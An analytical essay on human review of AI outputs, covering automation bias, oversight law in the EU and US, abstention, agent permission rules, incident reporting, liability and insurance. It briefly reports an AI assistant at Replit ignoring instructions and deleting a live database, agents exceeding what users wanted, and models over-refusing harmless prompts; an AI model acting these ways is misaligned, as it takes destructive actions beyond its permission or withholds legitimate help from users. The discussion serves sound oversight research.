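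Reviewers who trust a system too much check its work even less. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. When told that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none.

Human attention also drifts when nothing goes wrong. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona after driving itself for just under 20 minutes. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes that as long enough for the car's operator to become complacent. We can't tell from one crash how quickly attention fades in someone who reads letters.

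The evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on AI is weak. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave in to wrong advice about as often with a time limit as without one, though their estimates seemed to be further off under the limit. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, time limits lowered overall accuracy, but people relied on the chatbot about as much as they did without a limit.

Human review gives less protection when the reviewer lacks expertise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. People may not notice that they lack the skill to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people who supervised an AI coding agent. Participants were confident but missed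 defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

Some outputs take nearly as long to check as to produce. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. An employer that tracks only hours will prefer the second analyst. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages, in which AI-drafted replies often created more editing work than they saved. If checking a draft takes as much time as the draft saves, reviewed use isn't worthwhile, even if the reviewer catches every error.

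### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies make matters worse. The promise of review makes a flawed tool seem legitimate, because an agency can justify adopting it by pointing to the official who will check it. When the tool harms someone, that official takes the blame, although the vendor built it and managers chose it.

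Herzberg's death illustrates how blame can shift to the operator. The car warned its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. Investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone. They also found that Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and had done too little to guard against inattention. The operator was at fault, but Uber had designed a job that people do badly. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

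Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it.

One reply is that the first claim is too general, since review did remove most of the serious errors in speech-recognition notes and its design can be improved. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its answer, and in which explanations reduced over-reliance if checking was easy compared with doing the task alone. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, describes an experiment in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people recognise the bias. But having people decide first uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, and it doesn't eliminate over-reliance.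 The pathologists had all made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, and they still dropped more right judgements (38) than wrong ones (29).

A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers miss different errors. Two independent reviewers who each catch half the errors will together catch three-quarters. In the letter example, however, two €3 checks cost the full €6 the draft saves. Adding reviewers also can't make up for a task that is too hard. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that peer reviewers of scientific papers found only a quarter to a third of planted errors and that training helped little.

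AI readers are cheaper, but they often miss the same errors. The same paper cites a panel of nine model judges that was worth about two independent votes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, got better results from pooling. The best single system found 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, and all the systems together found 93. The other seven were all omissions, like a drug missing from a letter. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which pooling would also increase.

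Planted errors can also test the reviewers. Airport security services add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans to measure how many the screeners catch and to give them something to find. A hospital could similarly plant errors in AI-drafted letters, as long as it removed them before the letters went out. If a reviewer caught 16 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%, which doesn't quite establish that review is worth its cost in the €500 case. Catching 40 of 50 would narrow the range to 67% to 89%. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including omissions, or the test wouldn't measure how well reviewers catch real errors.

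Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the system and enough time to exercise that authority. Whether this makes people safer depends on whether the reviewers or the system are right more often. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. In a US study described by Walter, Stevenson and Doleac found that if judges had followed an algorithm's recommendations, far fewer people would have gone to prison, with no loss of public safety.

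These replies weaken Green's claim that people can't provide useful oversight, but support the demand for evidence. Better design, second readers and authority all work in some settings and fail in others, and an agency can plant errors to test whether they work in its own. If it doesn't run such a test, Green is right that a named reviewer mostly provides someone to blame.

### What review changes in EU and US law

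The EU and the US treat human review differently when deciding how to regulate a system. Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. In the US, clinical decision support software can fall outside medical device regulation, partly because a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

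Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Better together*, an article on that provision, says overseers must be able to understand and respond to anomalies in the output. For most systems that identify people at a distance, the Act requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of it, but divides responsibility for reducing it unevenly between providers and deployers. Awareness may not achieve much, given that the physicians in Pakistan had just spent 20 hours learning to evaluate AI output critically.

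The US exemption rests on the sound idea that software is safer when its users can check it easily. In Lijo's model, making errors quicker to find reduces the number that get through, whereas a more accurate system often only saves time. But a doctor who can check the software may not do so. The Pakistani physicians could consult other sources and had more than 12 minutes per case, yet the planted errors misled some of them.

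The FDA takes automation bias into account, especially for urgent decisions. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticises the agency for supporting this concern with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. The criticism of that citation is fair, but the recent trials provide better evidence of automation bias, including in decisions that aren't urgent.

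On this evidence the EU's rule is the safer default, since a tool that ranks job applicants or patients can do much the same harm even when a person signs off on its output. However, regulators give a provider no credit for errors that are easy to spot when they classify its system. Neither regime requires anyone to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. Anthropic's policy doesn't either; it requires only a qualified reviewer with the authority to change the output. A hospital can therefore comply whether its doctors catch 80% of a tool's errors or 30%.

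## What can be done about costly errors once a system is in use?

A provider that can't foresee how people will use its system can still judge the stakes of each request as it arrives, or of each action just before an agent takes it. If a conversation about recipes turns to a child's insulin, stricter rules can apply from that message on, whatever the chatbot's risk tier.

A check on a deployed system's answers has to estimate how much harm a wrong answer could do and how likely the answer is to be wrong. Under Chow's rule, the more harm an error would do, the surer the system must be before it answers alone. A question about films needs no special treatment, but when a parent asks about insulin, the system can ask for missing facts, refer the parent to an emergency line or decline to suggest a dose.

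Asking the user for missing details may be the most useful of these, since the models in Healey and colleagues' tests mostly made errors when the question left out recent doses and meals. It also doesn't depend on the chatbot estimating its own confidence accurately.

### Recognising high-stakes requests

OpenAI announced a check of this kind in September 2025, saying ChatGPT would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model. The next month it reported that an updated GPT-5 responded as intended in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations for the test, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

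ChatGPT also recognised most of the medical emergencies in the tests by Ramaswamy and colleagues and the later respiratory test, but all of these tests supplied the symptoms. A real message may not show how costly an error would be. For example, "Is 12 units OK?" could come from a parent holding a syringe or a nursing student doing homework.

False alarms are a problem even for an accurate check, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an emergency, and a check catches 95% of emergencies but also flags 2% of everything else. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 emergencies and 1,998 harmless requests, so only about one in 22 flagged requests is an emergency. A provider can't sensibly refuse all the flagged requests, but it can ask each person one more question.

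### Declining when unsure

In OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame hallucination partly on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so that a model scores best by always guessing. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. A right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the required confidence. With a penalty of nine points, guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. The penalty corresponds to the cost of an error in Chow's rule, and a deployer could set it higher for questions about insulin than for questions about films.

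Models can make far fewer errors by declining to answer more often. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, though it gave slightly fewer right answers (22%, compared with 24% for o4-mini). The best 2026 models on Artificial Analysis' test also rarely gave a wrong answer when they lacked the right one.

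Better reasoning doesn't automatically make a model decline to answer when it should. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues gave 20 models questions that had no answer, rested on a false premise or left out necessary details. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at declining, on average. The models tested are now old, but the test covers cases like that of a parent who doesn't mention the last dose.

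Declining to answer can also do harm. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and found that models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. That test was about misuse, but the same trade-off occurs with accidental error. The chatbots that left many of Gardner's Spanish voting questions unanswered avoided wrong answers but also left people without right ones. Innolitics points out that under the FDA's August discussion paper, a medical product that refused too often would fail part of its safety testing. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce likewise asks the agency to count the harm of sending people to hospital needlessly as well as the harm of failing to send those who need to go.

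When the stakes are highest, models' confidence scores are too imprecise to help much, so the system has to recognise these requests by their type and refer the user elsewhere. That requires somewhere to refer people, and a parent seeking help at three in the morning may have only an emergency department an hour away.

### An office agent with three kinds of permission

Actions are easier to check than answers, because software can hold an action back until someone approves it. For example, an agent that handles a company's customer email could be allowed to draft replies, required to get a clerk's approval before sending them, and blocked from deleting customer records.

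In an invented example, each action saves €2 of staff time, and one action in a hundred goes wrong. Requiring approval costs €0.50 per action and catches 60% of the errors.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Worth without approval | Worth with approval | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | €1 | €1.99 | €1.50 | Go ahead |
| Send it | €300 | −€1.00 | €0.30 | Ask first |
| Delete a record | €20,000 | −€198.00 | −€78.50 | Never |

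A customer asks for a copy of an invoice. The agent drafts a reply and attaches an invoice. A clerk reviewing the draft sees the address, text and attachment on one screen and notices that the invoice belongs to another customer with the same surname. If the agent then swaps the attachment, any approval already given should lapse, because the clerk hasn't seen the new file.

The company may also be able to make an action safer instead of banning it. If the agent archives records, and a mistake costs €20 to reverse, archiving is worth €1.80 without approval.

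These limits should be in the email system and the database, not only in the agent's instructions. Replit's assistant ignored its instructions, but it could not have deleted a live database if the database had blocked it from deleting data. The limits also have to cover every action that has the same effect. An agent that can't delete a record but can edit it could replace every field with a blank, and one that can't send email might still send a calendar invitation with the wrong file attached.

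### How often agents ask first

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (January 2025) describes tests of an early agent that used a web browser. In 100 trial tasks, a version without safeguards made 13 mistakes. Five were hard to undo or could have been serious, such as an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder on the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the agent to ask before consequential steps. Across 607 test tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. At that rate, an agent that takes a thousand such steps a month would take 80 of them without approval.

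The best figures on agents in real use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which examined how business customers' agents used tools. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, though that is still 8,000 in every million, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and couldn't see what happened outside its own service, so it may have missed some human checks and counted others that didn't happen.

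People also stop approving each step as they get used to an agent. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so some had switched from approving steps to watching for trouble. Watching works for mistakes someone can undo, but interrupting the agent doesn't help once it has sent an email.

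Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to a March 2026 post on Anthropic's engineering blog. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything may stop reading them. Anthropic therefore built a classifier to decide which actions to block. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what the user wanted. Although the sample is small, the results suggest that such a filter could spare people most of the interruptions but would miss too much to protect a database by itself.

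### Monitoring and incident reports

Checks at the moment of use will miss some errors, so regulators also require companies to look for harm afterwards. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life (Article 72) and must report serious incidents (Article 73). Medical device law has similar duties.

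| Rules | Who reports | What they report | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Provider, to a national authority | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches |
| EU device law | Manufacturer, to a national authority | Incidents that caused, or could have caused, death or serious harm to health | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious harm; 2 for a public health threat |
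| US device law | Manufacturer, to the FDA | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| US device law | Hospital, to the manufacturer and, for deaths, also the FDA | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |

Under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. The provider must investigate, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could hide the cause. If the AI is a medical device, device law covers the reporting of injuries, and the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. In practice, these duties will begin when the other high-risk duties do, which is December 2027 for most listed uses.

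The AI Act requires a report only when harm has happened, whereas medical device law in the EU and the US also covers some near misses. If a nurse stops a device from giving a tenfold overdose, its maker may have to report it. The AI Act would not require a report if a dispatcher noticed that software had put a heart attack at the bottom of the queue and sent an ambulance anyway, even though another dispatcher might miss the same error.

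Even a reportable event can be hard to describe. In a December 2025 letter to the FDA, the American Hospital Association pointed out that the agency's reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and suggested adding details specific to AI (AHA, 2025). For example, a program that has slowly become less accurate on older patients hasn't malfunctioned in the usual sense, and no single patient's record would show the decline.

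Most harm from general chatbots is never reported to these systems. Suppose a parent follows wrong dosing advice from a chatbot and the child arrives at hospital with dangerously low blood sugar. The doctors treat the child and record the blood sugar, but they may not ask where the dose came from, and the parent may not realise the advice was wrong. The chatbot's provider has the conversation but doesn't know about the hospital visit. Since the chatbot is neither an authorised device nor, for this use, a high-risk system, nobody has to file a report under the rules in the table.

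Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk are one partial exception, because they must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code of practice for these models sets deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. But the provider first has to learn of the harm and connect it to the model, which it is likely to do only if someone complains, sues or talks to a reporter.

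The gap also affects which uses regulators notice. The European Commission can consider past harm when it revises the high-risk list, but Article 73 requires reports only about uses that are already high-risk. Evidence about other uses has to come from courts, researchers and journalists. Incident reports also rarely include the total number of uses, so even a long list of them can't show whether a system fails once in a hundred uses or once in a million.

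### The FDA's proposed trade

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, which also introduced the two-axis risk grid, raises the possibility of relying more on monitoring. The agency is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about the benefits and risks of a generative AI device in return for stronger checks after sale. Crowell & Moring list three:

- rerunning the tests from before the sale, with the same pass marks;
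- having clinicians review a sample of real conversations;
- watching for a decline in performance as patients, data or the underlying model change.

The maker could agree with the FDA in advance on some future changes and then make them without a new submission. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do part of the monitoring.

Innolitics argues for requiring less study before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It says a study before sale tests one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, including those that appear when a cloud company changes the model without telling the device maker. Innolitics has lobbied for this since 2024 and works for companies that would save money, but its point about changing models is sound, because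 a trial of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

The main objection is that patients are exposed to the errors while the maker is still finding them. Suppose an app gives advice in 10,000 conversations a week and makes a severe error in one out of 1,000. Clinicians who review 500 conversations a week need about six weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing one severe error, assuming they recognise it. By then the app has made about 60. If the clinicians had reviewed 3,000 conversations in a shadow deployment, where patients don't see the app's advice, they would have had the same chance of finding the fault before it could harm anyone.

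Waiting can harm patients too. If people without the app would suffer 30 such errors a week instead of 10, a six-week delay would lead to 120 more errors than an immediate launch. Before testing, nobody knows whether patients would suffer more errors with the app or without it. Launching immediately is therefore easier to defend for a product that already has good evidence of beating what patients would otherwise use, and for errors that someone can reverse. It is hardest to defend for something like insulin advice to parents, where one error can be fatal and the parent is unlikely to report it. Monitoring is most useful for problems that testing before launch can't catch, such as those caused by later changes to the model.

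Patients could also get the lighter review before sale without the monitoring meant to follow it, since Lenz notes that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. A pilot programme called TEMPO goes further by letting companies collect real-world data while exempt from authorisation before sale, according to MedTech Dive. One of the companies, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

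*GenAI*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with competing views. According to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, they came from patients, healthcare organisations and device companies. The Chamber of Commerce wants requirements, including those after sale, to rise gradually with risk. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage makers to design products around the categories instead of the danger.

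Commenters also disagree about who should be responsible for safety and performance. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be accountable, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own products, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). But device makers have resisted fixed monitoring duties. In an earlier consultation on AI devices, the trade group AdvaMed told the FDA that "duplicative or prescriptive" requirements could harm safety and innovation, and that existing quality rules were robust, according to MedTech Dive. If device makers get easier entry to the market and keep monitoring flexible, the FDA will have little assurance that they will ever supply the missing evidence.

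### Making the responsible party pay

*Liability* means that whoever is legally responsible for a harm has to pay for it. The amount depends on what happened, so nobody has to forecast it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because the chatbot on the airline's website had given wrong information about bereavement fares. No regulator had graded the chatbot, and the tribunal only had to work out how much the mistake had cost the passenger.

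Having to compensate people for errors also changes what an organization does before any error happens. In the earlier example, a clinic sent AI-drafted letters unchecked because an error cost it €50, while the patient lost €5,000. If every injured patient won full compensation, the clinic would bear the whole loss and stop using the tool. If only one in ten did, an error would cost the clinic €550 on average. Checked letters would then be worth €1.90 each to the clinic and unchecked ones €0.50, so it would start checking. But once the patients' full losses are included, even checked letters lose about €7.10 each, so the clinic would still be using a tool that does more harm than good.

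The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker is liable for a defect even if it was not negligent, and can't exclude that liability in its terms of service. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, and earlier ones stay under the 1985 rules.

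A patient would often be unable to prove a defect in a language model, so the directive helps in two ways. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A maker can generally escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may remove that defence. The maker remains responsible for defects caused by its own later updates.

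The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. Therefore, if a CV-ranking tool puts a qualified applicant last, the applicant has no claim under the directive and has to rely on national law, including the rules against discrimination. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

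It is less clear whether a parent could claim for wrong insulin advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a reader who had a toxic reaction after following advice in an Austrian newspaper column to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The correct time was two to five minutes. The court decided that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the harm came from the information, not the paper. Under the revised directive, information is still not a product. A chatbot's maker could argue that its answers are information, and the parent could reply that software which produces dangerous doses is itself unsafe. The parent has the better argument, since the program generates the dose in response to that child's details, but no court has yet applied the new rules to a chatbot.

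### What insurers will cover

Insurance turns an uncertain future claim into a regular premium. If insurers charge less for safer systems, a company has a reason to reduce errors before anyone sues. An insurer can also make tests or human approval a condition of cover, as fire insurers do with sprinklers. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pay for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. A drop in accuracy from 95% to 85% might qualify. To sell such a policy, the insurer has to measure the tool's error rate, a step the EU's risk tiers don't require.

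Other insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and management policies that would apply to almost any use of AI. Exclusions may make a company more cautious because it has to pay for errors itself. They can also leave an injured person with a valid claim against a company that cannot pay.

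Shared errors are a particular problem for insurers. Suppose 10,000 clinics each have a 1% chance a year of a €100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, an insurer expects about 100 of them, or €10 million, and will rarely see more than 130. If all the clinics use the same model and one faulty update would affect them all, the expected loss is still €10 million a year, but it comes from a 1% chance of owing €1 billion. An insurer that sets its premiums to cover only the average annual loss can't expect to survive a loss that large.

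Liability also fails when the harm is spread across many people. If a chatbot's wrong answer costs each of a million people €5, hardly anyone will sue, and the provider may never pay any of the €5 million. Collective lawsuits can help if the victims know they are victims, but someone who missed a vote or a job interview because of a wrong answer often doesn't.

A company can't lose more than it owns, so a start-up with €2 million that risks causing €200 million of damage has little financial reason to care about the last €198 million. Lawmakers could require it to buy insurance or set money aside before it operates, as they do for nuclear plants. But setting the required amount would again mean estimating in advance how much harm an error could do.
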